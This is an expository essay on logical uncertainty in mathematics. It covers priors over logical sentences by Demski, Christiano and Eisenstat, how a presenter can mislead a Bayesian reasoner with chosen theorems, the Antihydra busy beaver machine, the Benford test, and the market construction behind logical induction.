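The probability of a sentence is the chance that it eventually appears in the theory. Each extra symbol makes a sentence less likely to come up on any one draw, so short sentences tend to enter early and exclude longer ones that contradict them. The language has infinitely many variables and other symbols, distinguished by number. The grammar generates each number digit by digit, with a chance of 1/11 for each of the ten digits and 1/11 for stopping. The number 7 therefore has a chance of 1/121, and 77 a chance of 1/1,331.

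Suppose A comes up with probability 0.03 on each draw and "not A" with probability 0.01, and no other sentence affects them. Whichever comes up first excludes the other, so A has probability 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. In practice many other sentences matter, because "A and B", for example, would also exclude "not A".

Demski proves that the resulting probabilities are coherent. A logical truth never contradicts anything, so the procedure eventually draws it and keeps it. If the theory contains A, and A implies B, then any sentence that contradicts B also contradicts A and cannot be added, so the procedure eventually adds B too. In the end the theory contains each sentence or its negation, so the procedure amounts to drawing a complete theory at random.

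No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because no general method can decide whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation for a sentence A draws one theory after another and spends a limited time checking each new sentence for contradictions. If it finds one, it removes the sentence. When A or "not A" enters a theory, it adds one to the count for that side, raises the time limit for each check, and starts a new theory. The estimate is A's share of the total count. Both counts begin at 1, so the first estimate is 0.5. The estimates converge to A's probability because every contradiction takes only a finite time to find, and theories with undetected contradictions make up a smaller and smaller part of the sample. But no one can calculate in advance how long convergence takes.

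### Infinitely many axioms

PA has infinitely many induction axioms, and no finite, consistent list of sentences in the language of arithmetic implies them all. This makes it difficult to add sentences to a random theory one at a time, because however many of the axioms the theory already contains, a later sentence could contradict one that is still missing.

The simplest solution is to include all of PA from the start and discard any sentence that contradicts it. PA's axioms then have probability 1, and a program can still find every contradiction eventually because it can list the axioms. The other solution is to draw programs instead of sentences. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes this version, which its author developed with Fallenstein and Demski. The procedure feeds random bits to a universal machine and reads the output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole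 list is consistent with the theory so far, the procedure adds it to the theory. A short program can print all of PA's axioms, so a single draw can add them all. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the chance of this on the first draw is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* identifies this positive probability for infinite sets of axioms as the key advance over the original.

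The modified prior is approximable too. A program given the answers to the halting problem could check every list for consistency and carry out the procedure directly. Those answers are approximable, so an ordinary program can use its current guesses at them and revise its estimates as the guesses improve.

### What is unsatisfactory about it

Demski acknowledges that under his prior, the probability of a rule does not approach 1 as one conditions on more of its instances. One example is the machine whose ball goes round forever, although PA can't prove that it does. Because PA is included from the start, "the ball is not out after n steps" is a theorem for every n and already has probability 1, so conditioning on these instances changes nothing. But TOP, the false statement that the ball reaches the top chute, is consistent with PA and has some fixed chance of coming up on the first draw.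 Its probability can never fall below that chance, so the prior violates the Gaifman condition. Demski notes that this fits the semantics of first-order logic, where the instances don't imply the rule, but he considers it undesirable in other cases. Sawin and Demski's theorem leaves open the possibility of fixing this for particular rules, but no coherent and approximable prior can fix it for every true Π₁ sentence.

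*Results from MIRI's December Workshop* discusses another objection, that the prior still gives a particular case a probability of about 0.5 after we condition on some property Q holding for 90 percent of numbers. Suppose we condition on Q holding for exactly 90 of the first 100 numbers. For a number that comes up early, the sentences "Q holds" and "Q does not hold" are about equally short, so the procedure is about equally likely to add either one first. On average it settles about 20 numbers this way before it has used up the ten exceptions, after which the other 80 must all have Q. These probabilities are coherent, because the expected number of cases where Q holds is 20 × 0.5 + 80 × 1 = 90. But each early number gets a probability of about 0.5, when the evidence clearly suggests 0.9. A prior over simple patterns, such as "Q holds except at multiples of ten", would instead give more weight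 to patterns that fit the cases already seen and extend them to new ones.

Drawing programs at random was supposed to help the modified Demski prior predict data. The usual ideal for predicting data is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that the prior lacks Solomonoff induction's good properties on empirical problems, but describes the argument as a proof sketch with a gap at the end, so the matter is not settled.

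*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a later prior by Sam Eisenstat. This prior uses Demski's random draws but checks only whether the sentences are consistent under the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can always do with a truth table. Eisenstat combines these draws with a new way of updating on proofs, and the probabilities converge to a coherent assignment.

### Christiano's prior

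In a 2014 MIRI report, Paul Christiano assumes limited computation from the start and proposes a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updates those probabilities on observations. The algorithm enforces only some of the relations between sentences, and this partial enforcement matters most when the reasoner starts to refine her probabilities.

According to *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities*, Christiano gives every sentence a weight that decreases with its length, then looks for probabilities that follow these weights as far as the logical constraints allow. One constraint, that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, prevents long sentences from becoming improbable just because they are long. A reasoner who knows nothing about a sentence gives it 0.5, whether it has ten symbols or ten thousand. Length matters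 when there are more than two options. If exactly one of three hypotheses is true, for example, the shortest tends to get the highest probability.

The starting value of 0.5 is not always sensible. The reasoner would assign 0.5 to "This hundred-digit odd number is prime", although only about 1 in 115 such numbers is prime, and would have to derive or learn the lower figure. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* finds strong similarities between the deductions in Christiano's method and those in a method that works in the opposite direction, by choosing a few sentences and proving as many relations between them as time allows.

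Soares and Fallenstein found neither Demski's prior nor Christiano's fully satisfactory. The table compares the priors on four desirable properties.

| Prior | Coherence | Weight on PA | Gaifman condition | Approximability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and colleagues | Yes | Probability 1, with PA's axioms as given knowledge | Yes | No, once it covers arithmetic |
| Demski, drawing sentences | Yes | Probability 1 if PA is included from the start | No | Yes |
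| Modified version, drawing programs | Yes | Positive even without PA at the start; 1 with it | No | Yes |
| Christiano | Only for the relations it enforces | Depends on which axioms it enforces | Impossible if its limit is coherent, approximable and certain of PA | Designed as a tractable algorithm |

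## Why is refining these probabilities called the whole problem in miniature?

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a prior that a program can approximate, because a limited reasoner could then begin with rough estimates and improve them as she thinks. In their view, this search for better and better probabilities captures "the whole problem of reasoning under logical uncertainty in miniature". They make the claim in one sentence and don't defend it separately, but their discussion suggests an argument:

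1. Any question about what a computation will do is a question about whether some sentence of arithmetic is true.
2. To have limited powers of deduction is to have limited knowledge of which sentences are true.
3. To think for longer is to improve one's estimates of them.

If all three statements are correct, someone who knew how to refine her probabilities well would have solved the problem of logical uncertainty.

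### How far the argument holds

The construction of TOP supports the first statement, since the same method works for any program. The statement also covers questions with numerical answers. To find out how many times the lift runs, someone can ask about each binary digit of the answer.

A reasoner with limited deduction has to work out which sentences are worth examining as well as which are true. With sixty gates, she can check in only a minute that the gates count in binary, but she first has to think of it. An assignment over all sentences includes that one among infinitely many others, and she can't tell from its probability that it is the useful one to examine.

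The third statement is the weakest, because thinking also involves deciding what to work out next and when to stop. The model covers some of this. "TOP has a proof of under a thousand lines" is a sentence of arithmetic, so she can give it a probability before she starts to search. But how much the answer is worth to her, which was part of Savage's question about the cost of thinking, depends on her aims as well as on arithmetic.

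"The whole problem" is therefore an overstatement if the problem includes managing thought. It is more plausible as a claim about belief alone, provided that "refining" covers every way of improving an estimate. MIRI later divided logical uncertainty into two subproblems: recognizing logical relations, such as A implying B, and recognizing frequencies, as when someone who can't settle a claim gives it a probability of 0.9 because 90 percent of similar claims have been true.

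Soares and Fallenstein's sketch of refinement uses only logical relations. They suggest that a limited reasoner can treat any assignment of truth values as an impossible possibility until she finds a contradiction in it, at which point she must discard it.

### Refining TOP and ODD

For example, let ODD again be the sentence that the flap machine with sixty gates runs its lift an odd number of times. The reasoner starts with four equally likely cases. Each time she refutes one, she removes it and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to 1.

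| TOP | ODD | At the start | After proving "ODD implies TOP" | After proving "TOP implies ODD" | After proving ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| true | false | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| false | true | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| false | false | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Probability of TOP | | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The outlet flap starts at "bottom" and flips at every lift, so she can refute first the case where only ODD is true and then the case where only TOP is true. Once she has proved ODD, one case remains.

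Thinking longer does not improve every estimate at every step. TOP is true, so her estimate improved when it rose to 2/3 and got worse when it fell back to 1/2, although she had proved another theorem in between. If she had proved the two implications in the opposite order, her estimate would have fallen to 1/3 before returning to 1/2.

It does help on average, judged by her own probabilities. At the start, her expected squared error for TOP is 1/4. She gives "ODD implies TOP" a probability of 3/4. If it holds, her probability for TOP rises to 2/3, with an expected squared error of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. If it fails, ODD is true and TOP is false, so no error remains. Before checking the implication, she therefore expects an error of 3/4 × 2/9 = 1/6, down from 1/4. This assumes that she decides to check it without knowing the result.

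### Christiano's relaxation

The full table for two sentences has four rows, but the table for sixty sentences has 2⁶⁰, one for every drop that the sixty-gate machine makes. A reasoner who kept the full table would do no better than one who simulated the machine.

In a 2014 report, Paul Christiano makes the updating tractable by relaxing the consistency requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues group his method with Hacking's and Demski's because all three let a reasoner ignore an implication until she has proved it.

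A partial requirement can save a lot of work. If she has a chain of sixty sentences and knows only how each one relates to its neighbors, she can keep 59 tables of four rows each, 236 rows in all, and require only that neighboring tables agree about the sentence they share.

The saving can leave a contradiction undetected when the relations form a loop. Suppose a conjecture F implies that A and B have different truth values, and likewise B and C, and A and C. This is impossible with only two truth values, so F is false. But a reasoner who never considers F with more than two of the others at once will find no contradiction and may leave F at 0.5. Christiano set out to manage this difficulty.

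His abstract, which MIRI published with its notice of the report, also describes mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains what people observe. Observations can then be evidence about mathematics. For example, suppose a physical copy of a ten-gate machine follows its plans 95 percent of the time and otherwise sends the ball to the wrong chute. If a reasoner assigns 0.5 to the machine's TOP, which is a sentence of arithmetic, and then sees the ball come out at the top, she should raise that probability to 0.95.

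### How true theorems can mislead

In the table, the theorem "ODD implies TOP" raised the probability of TOP from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone who chooses which theorems the reasoner sees can keep raising it this way, even when TOP is false.

Suppose the outlet flap starts at "top" instead, so that the ball leaves at the bottom, but she hasn't worked this out. A presenter picks three sentences about other machines, A₁, A₂ and A₃. She gives each a probability of 1/2 and treats them as independent of one another and of TOP. The presenter knows that all three are false and that PA can refute them. A sentence that PA can refute implies everything, so "A₁ implies TOP", "A₂ implies TOP" and "A₃ implies TOP" are all theorems. He shows her these three theorems.

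If TOP is true, the implications hold whatever the truth values of A₁, A₂ and A₃, so all eight combinations remain. If TOP is false, only the combination where all three are false remains. The nine remaining cases are equally likely, so she now assigns TOP probability 8/9. With k sentences of this kind, this probability is 2ᵏ/(2ᵏ + 1).

| Implications shown | Probability of TOP |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
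| 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 8/9 |
| 10 | 1,024/1,025 |

Everything she has seen is true, and she has updated correctly, but what the presenter left out misled her. If he also proved that A₁, A₂ and A₃ are false, the implications would give her no evidence about TOP, and her probability for it would return to 1/2.

He can instead lower her probability for TOP by showing that it implies theorems she doesn't yet recognize as theorems. If she gives each a probability of 1/2, each implication halves her odds for TOP. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, by which one can divide a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The result depends on the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, and someone who finds the result incredible may come to doubt the axiom.

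Demski gives a theorem, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, that this kind of manipulation is always possible against a reasoner who meets four conditions: a program can compute her probabilities, she respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not", she never gives a theorem probability 0, and she updates on theorems in the Bayesian way. If she is unsure of a sentence, some series of theorems will drive its probability as high or as low as the presenter likes.

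To lower the probability of TOP, the presenter needs a theorem t whose probability given TOP is at most 1/2. If there were none, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given TOP, and every sentence that PA refutes would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by comparing her probabilities given TOP with 1/2.

No program that always answers can do that. Gödel's methods give us a sentence R that is equivalent to "the program classifies R as refutable". If the program classifies R as refutable, PA can prove R by reproducing the calculation. If the program classifies R as a theorem, PA can refute R in the same way. The program gets R wrong in both cases, so a suitable t must exist.

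The presenter then shows her "TOP implies t", which is a theorem because t is. She keeps all the probability of the cases where TOP is false, but at most half the probability of the cases where TOP is true, so the odds of TOP fall by at least half. Her new probabilities are still of the type that the theorem covers, so he can use the same method again. To raise the probability of TOP, he uses statements that PA refutes, as he did with A₁, A₂ and A₃.

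If PA settles the sentence, a proof or disproof will eventually end the manipulation, but until then she can be arbitrarily wrong. Demski worries less about hostile presenters than about reasoners who mislead themselves, since anyone who searches for proofs has to choose an order in which to look. Someone who mostly looks for statements that imply TOP could convince herself that it is true without any dishonest intent.

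### Taking the presenter into account

One reply is that she should consider why she is seeing these theorems. Demski reports that someone in a discussion at MIRI compared the situation to a ball pit. An observer who sees only blue balls will draw one conclusion if a person is picking them at random, and another if the person is looking for blue ones.

The reply works well in the simple example. Suppose there are twenty sentences like A₁, and the reasoner knows that the presenter will show her three true implications, chosen at random, if he can find three. If TOP is true, he has twenty to choose from. If TOP is false, he needs at least three of the twenty sentences to be false, which has probability about 0.9998. He could almost certainly have shown her three true implications either way, so she should keep her probability for TOP very close to 1/2.

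She could make this calculation because she knew his method. Demski had not found a good way to model such methods in general. His follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, sketches a result suggesting that manipulation is fairly easy. Even if each theorem lowers the odds by only 10 percent instead of half, the presenter can lower them by a factor of about 100 with 44 theorems.

Demski had hoped to avoid trouble by having the reasoner update on a sentence's provability instead of the sentence itself. This was meant to make her respond to a proof as she would have wanted to before seeing it. He proved that a presenter can manipulate her under this rule too, although the conditions differ slightly. He saw a conflict, because a reasoner who changes her mind in some way other than Bayesian updating would want to change her own method, while one who uses Bayesian updating is easier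 to manipulate. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he later called his assumptions about bounded rationality "highly questionable".

### Eisenstat's answer and its cost

Sam Eisenstat's prior, which *An Untrollable Mathematician* described in January 2018, keeps Bayesian updating but limits the manipulation. Its new idea is to treat the proofs the reasoner sees as the random draws in Demski's procedure. When she sees a proof of "A₁ implies TOP", she updates on this sentence having come up next, not just on its being true.

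To see the difference, suppose that TOP, "not TOP", A₁ and "not A₁" are all equally likely to come up on any draw, and ignore all other sentences. After she has seen "A₁ implies TOP", half of the possible next draws (TOP and A₁) make TOP true. A quarter ("not TOP") make it false. The remaining quarter ("not A₁") make the implication irrelevant and leave TOP at 1/2. Her probability for TOP is

1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.625,

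compared with 2/3 under the earlier method. If A₁ and its negation were a tenth as likely to come up as TOP and its negation, the result would be only about 0.52. The chances of all the sentences on a single draw add up to 1, so a presenter soon has to use sentences whose chances are tiny and whose effects are small.

The presenter can also move TOP's probability only within fixed bounds. As long as TOP is undecided, it could be drawn next, so its probability can't fall below the chance of that draw. Likewise, it can't rise above 1 minus the chance of drawing "not TOP". If each has a chance of 0.01, TOP's probability stays between 0.01 and 0.99 whatever theorems the presenter selects. It also converges, even if no proof ever settles TOP, and the limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order.

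Readers of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn version of the argument, discussed how much protection this gives. At most a hundred sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more. Every other sentence has a lower limit below 0.01, and for most long sentences the limits are so close to 0 and 1 that they hardly restrict a presenter. One reader found it unnatural to protect some instances of a general rule but not others that seem essentially the same.

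The prior also assumes that proofs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. A reasoner who has seen a hundred theorems in favor of TOP will still expect the next one to be a random draw. One commenter called this way of avoiding manipulation "a bit cheaty", because the reasoner never learns that somebody is choosing the proofs.

Computation is also a problem, because the truth table used to check each draw for consistency doubles in size with each new basic sentence. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes the general method of estimating such priors, by drawing many samples and counting, as "not very efficient". Eisenstat's result shows that a Bayesian reasoner can resist this kind of manipulation in principle, but does not provide a practical method. Logical induction, developed by Garrabrant and colleagues, also resists it but is not exactly Bayesian.

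### A six-state machine that nobody can predict

The Busy Beaver problem is to find the longest time a Turing machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before it halts. For two tape symbols and five states, the answer is 47,176,870 steps, according to bbchallenge, a project devoted to the problem. Nobody knows the answer for six states. One obstacle is Antihydra, a machine fully specified by a table with twelve entries. A contributor known as mxdys reported its unusual behavior in June 2024.

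Antihydra in effect carries out a simple calculation. It starts with the number 8 and repeatedly adds half the number to itself, rounding the half down:

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, …

A counter b starts at 0. It goes up by 2 for each even number and down by 1 for each odd number. The machine halts if b ever reaches −1, which happens once there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

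"Antihydra halts" is a sentence of arithmetic of the same form as TOP. To estimate its probability, BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* treats whether each new number is odd or even as a fair coin flip. The counter then takes a random walk, going up 2 or down 1 with equal probability.

Let r be the chance that such a walk ever gets one place below where it is now. It may go down at once, with probability 1/2. Otherwise it goes up 2 and then has to come down three places. It can't skip a place on the way down, so the chance of this is r³. Therefore

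r = 1/2 + r³/2.

One solution is r = 1, but the walk rises by half a place per step on average, so it is not certain to come down. The only other solution between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. From b, the counter has to come down b + 1 places to reach −1, so the chance of ever halting is

((√5 − 1)/2)ᵇ⁺¹.

The simulation supplies the values of b, and the estimate changes with each one:

| Number just processed | Odd or even | Counter b | Estimated chance of ever halting |
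|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 0 | 0.618 |
| 8 | even | 2 | 0.236 |
| 12 | even | 4 | 0.090 |
| 18 | even | 6 | 0.034 |
| 27 | odd | 5 | 0.056 |
| 40 | even | 7 | 0.021 |
| 60 | even | 9 | 0.0081 |
| 90 | even | 11 | 0.0031 |
| 135 | odd | 10 | 0.0050 |

Before the first step, halting seems more likely than not. Eight steps later, its chance seems to be about 1 in 200. BusyBeaverWiki reports a simulation of 2³⁸ steps (about 275 billion), after which b was above 2³⁷. On average, the random walk would be at 2³⁷ after that many steps, so b has grown much as the coin tosses would suggest. The formula now gives a chance of halting below 3 × 10⁻²⁸⁷²³⁰⁴²⁵⁶⁵.

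BusyBeaverWiki still lists the question as unsolved. According to a February 2026 revision of its *BB(6)* page, contributors have found several six-state machines with similarly difficult halting problems. For all but one of them, probabilistic arguments indicate either that the machine very probably halts or that it very probably doesn't.

The estimate is not a proof because the starting number determines every later number, whereas coin tosses are random. The same rule can behave quite differently from another start. If the number is 1, half of it rounds down to 0, so it stays at 1 and is odd forever. If the counter were at 10 at that point, the formula would give a chance of halting of about 0.005, but the machine would be certain to halt eleven steps later. The numbers that start from 8 show no sign of such a pattern, but nobody has proved that none will appear.

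BusyBeaverWiki connects the question to a long-standing problem about the powers of 3/2. Each number in the list is 1 more than the whole-number part of K × (3/2)ⁿ, for some fixed K. Whether these whole-number parts are odd or even is closely related to how the fractional parts of such products are spread between 0 and 1. Mathematicians don't know how to determine that spread. A proof that odd and even numbers are equally common in the long run would not settle the question by itself, because it would not rule out a long enough run of odd numbers after the simulation ends.

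Running the simulation longer can settle whether the machine halts only if it does halt. If it runs forever, each further step shows only that it hasn't halted yet, and there may be no proof in PA that it never will.

A careful reasoner should also not adopt the formula's tiny figure as her own probability, because the figure assumes that the coin-toss model is right. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the numbers have a hidden pattern, and a 1 in 100 chance that the machine halts if they do. Her probability of halting is then about 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the model, so another billion steps of simulation would reduce it only if they gave her more reason to trust the model.

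## Can a reasoner learn the odds before it can compute the answers?

The coin-toss estimate for Antihydra needed a person to look at the machine and guess that its odd and even numbers behave like tosses. A program that had seen the results of many similar machines might find suitable odds without that help. To study this, we replace the single box with an endless row of boxes. Let TOPₙ be the sentence that machine n drops its ball into the top chute. The plans of each machine are easy to write down and every ball is certain to come out, so PA either proves or refutes each TOPₙ. But the reasoner has to give a probability for TOPₙ on day n, long before the answer comes.

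Suppose nobody can work out what machine n does before day 2ⁿ. On day 1,000 the reasoner must give a probability for TOP₁₀₀₀, but she knows the outcomes of only nine machines. On day one million she knows nineteen.

Convergence to a coherent assignment does not help her here. Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* that a program could give TOPₙ any probability until it has run the computation, then switch to 0 or 1. Its probabilities would still be coherent in the limit, but they would be useless when she needs them.

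### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a minimum standard for programs that have to answer within a time limit. By Benford's law, the first digit of numbers in many natural collections is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which for the digit 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301.

The powers of 3 provably follow the law. A number begins with 1 exactly when the fractional part of its base-ten logarithm is below log₁₀ 2, about 0.301. Multiplying by 3 adds log₁₀ 3, about 0.477, to the logarithm. Because log₁₀ 3 is irrational, the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of powers that begin with 1 approaches log₁₀ 2. Of the first twenty powers of 3, six begin with 1.

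The test uses powers of 3 that are far too large to compute. In arrow notation, 3↑k means 3ᵏ. A double arrow repeats the single-arrow operation, a triple arrow repeats the double-arrow operation, and so on. So 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of this number.

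The nth sentence of the test states that the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3, with n arrows, is 1. A program passes if its probability for the nth sentence approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows. The time limit may grow as fast as a function with any fixed number of arrows, but the number of arrows in the sentences increases with n, so 3↑ⁿ3 eventually exceeds any such limit.

A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the program. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a generalized test, which covers every sequence that looks like tosses of a biased coin. They call such a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p. A quick program W may pick out some of its sentences in any way it likes, for example every seventh one. Among the first m that W picks, the fraction of true sentences must differ from p by less than

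c × (length of W) × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant for the whole sequence. Apart from c and the length of W, this margin is about 0.015 for 10,000 sentences and 0.0016 for a million. Garrabrant and colleagues chose the formula because real coin tosses would almost surely stay within it, for some c, and no formula that shrinks faster has this property. A long program gets a wider margin because there are many long programs, and some of them will pick out an unusual selection by luck.

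A program that passes the generalized test passes the original one only if the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern, and nobody has proved that they do.

### An algorithm that passes

For the Nth sentence, the algorithm considers the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It also considers all pairs of short programs, X and Y, that accept this sentence within the time limit. Each program defines a class of sentences. For each pair, the algorithm goes through the earlier sentences that belong to both classes and stops at the first one whose truth it can't establish in time. Let Q be the number it has collected, and F the fraction of them that are true. A candidate probability P then gets a penalty, which is the larger of

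- the length of X in bits, and
- |F − P| × √Q / (length of Y × √(log log Q)).

For each Y, the algorithm finds the X that gives the smallest penalty. P's score is the largest of these minimum penalties, and the algorithm outputs a P with the lowest score.

Suppose that 70 percent of the machines send the ball to the top, with no pattern that a quick program could use. Let Z be a program that recognizes the sentences TOPₙ. If P is close to 0.7, choosing Z as X keeps the penalty below a fixed bound for every Y, because the frequency in any quickly computed selection from the sequence stays close to 0.7. If P is 0.4, choosing Z as Y makes the penalty grow. No short X can pick out a large part of the sequence where the frequency is 0.4, so the misfit stays near 0.3 while Q grows. If Z is 50 bits long, the second part of the penalty is about 0.14 after 1,000 outcomes, 3.7 after a million and 35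 after 100 million. It eventually exceeds any fixed bound, so 0.4 ends up with a larger penalty than 0.7.

The algorithm is slow, but its running time is not far above T(N), the time limit it gives to the programs it simulates, growing at most in proportion to T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N). Garrabrant and colleagues did not know whether the algorithm's probabilities converge for sentences that the axioms leave undecided. They also asked whether any program could both pass the generalized test and converge to a coherent assignment.

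### What inductive coherence adds

*Inductive Coherence* approaches the problem through logical relations instead of frequencies. It concerns sequences of sentences that a program can write out quickly, meaning that the time for the nth sentence grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. The proofs of these sentences may be far longer. A program that revises its estimates in stages is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

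1. Its probability for a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If each sentence of a quick sequence provably implies the next, the stage-n estimates for the nth sentences converge.
3. If PA proves for every n that exactly one of three sentences is true, and a program can write the three sequences quickly, the stage-n estimates for the nth three tend to a sum of 1.

Suppose machine n is a flap machine with n gates in a row, and let ODDₙ be the sentence that its lift runs an odd number of times. PA proves that TOPₙ and ODDₙ are equivalent. So exactly one of TOPₙ, "not TOPₙ" and a contradiction is true, and the same goes for ODDₙ, "not TOPₙ" and a contradiction. By the last condition, the estimates in each set of three have a sum that tends to 1. Subtracting one sum from the other shows that the difference between the estimates for TOPₙ and ODDₙ tends to 0. This holds for the estimates made at stage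 n, even if the shortest proofs of the equivalences are far too long to find by then.

By grouping each theorem with two contradictions, we can show that the condition also implies that the estimate for the nth theorem in a quick sequence tends to 1. For the flap machines, every TOPₙ is a theorem, so the stage-n estimate for TOPₙ tends to 1, even though the ball needs 2ⁿ drops to get out.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct an inductively coherent program by modifying the version of Demski's prior that draws programs at random. At stage n, their procedure runs 2ⁿ random programs for up to 2ⁿ steps each. It rejects a program's list of sentences if a proof of length at most 2ⁿ shows that the list conflicts with the sentences already accepted. It also rejects a list if accepting it would mean that, for some sentence, neither the sentence nor its negation could be added. The procedure will eventually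 draw a list of theorems that passes these checks, and it will reject any list that contradicts the theorems once its search for contradictions is long enough.

They had no reason to expect that an inductively coherent program would learn frequencies. If a computation returns 1 on a tenth of its inputs, and no quick method does better than always answering 0.1, the program might still give some other probability. They did not yet know how to combine their conditions with the approach behind the Benford test.

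### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (2016) achieved both with a single condition, which Garrabrant and colleagues explain using a stock market. The probability of a sentence is the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The condition is weaker than the rule against Dutch books because it only requires that dealers with limited computing power cannot exploit the prices.

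A market is a program that, on each day n, gives every sentence a price Pₙ between 0 and 1. A deductive process is a program that releases theorems over time, and Dₙ is the finite collection it has released by day n. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that chooses a strategy for each day. The strategy determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day. These numbers must vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. Only efficient traders matter, meaning those that compute the strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

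Finally, we need to value a trader's holdings while the truth of many sentences is still unknown. We call an assignment of true and false to all sentences plausible on day n if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem in Dₙ true. Each plausible assignment gives the holdings a value, counting the cash the trader has spent or received. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all plausible assignments, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor.

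In the simplest case of exploitation, the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the deductive process has released the theorem, the trader gains 50 cents on each share and can no longer lose money.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. If an undecided sentence G costs 20 cents and "not G" costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Every plausible assignment makes one of the two sentences true, so the shares are worth $10, and the trader doesn't need to know what G is about. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this an important difference from methods that combine many experts' forecasts, because a trader can correct one inconsistency in the prices without predicting anything.

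### A price stuck at 0.4

Suppose that 70 percent of the machines send the ball to the top, again with no quick pattern, but the market always prices TOPₙ at 0.4 on day n. A trader that buys one share in each new sentence pays 40 cents for a share worth 70 cents on average. Over 1,000 machines, it spends $400 and eventually receives about $700, for a profit of about $300.

This trader does not yet meet the definition of exploiting the market. By day 1,000 it has spent the $400, but PA has settled only nine of its shares. Some plausible assignment makes the other 991 worthless, leaving the trader down at least $391. Its worst-case loss grows every day, without limit.

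The proof that Garrabrant and colleagues give avoids this by never letting the trader hold more than one unsettled share in total. In our example, the trader could buy as follows:

| Purchase | Machine, and day of purchase | Day on which PA settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 512 |
| 4 | 513 | 2⁵¹³, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁵⁴ |

The trader never risks more than the 40 cents it paid for the current share. It could still lose money on an unlucky series of machines. But a quick program chooses its purchases, and we assumed that no such program can find a selection where the frequency differs from 70 percent in the long run. After enough purchases, more than 60 percent of the shares have paid out, and the trader has gained at least 20 cents per share on average. Its early losses are finite and its later gains grow without limit, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor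 therefore cannot keep the price at 0.4.

The table also shows how weak this pressure can be. At an average gain of 30 cents a share, the cautious trader needs about 1,000 purchases to make $300, and the fourth ties up its money for about 10¹⁵⁴ days. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they designed the traders in their sketches to make the proofs easy, and that cleverer traders could profit sooner.

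### How to compute such prices

A program can produce prices that no efficient trader exploits, for any deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues build it in four steps.

1. List all efficient traders. No program can tell in general whether another program is efficient, so the list pairs every program with every possible time limit of the permitted kind. If a program exceeds its limit or produces no valid strategy, it makes no trade that day.
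2. Give each trader a budget. The algorithm scales down any trade that could take a trader more than b dollars into debt under some plausible assignment, and does this for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
3. Combine all these traders into one large trader, which multiplies the trades of the kth trader with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The sum of all the possible losses, b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, is $2. The losses of the large trader therefore have a limit, and if any single trader exploits the market, the large trader does too.
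4. Each day, choose prices at which the large trader's new trades gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under any assignment of truth values. Over all days, its gains then add up to less than $1.

So the large trader cannot exploit the market, and neither can any efficient trader.

In step 4, the algorithm must choose prices even though the trades depend on them. Suppose each price is adjusted by adding the number of shares that the large trader would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, and the result is cut off at 0 and 1. The trades vary continuously with the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there are prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain. The algorithm then searches for fractions close enough to these prices.

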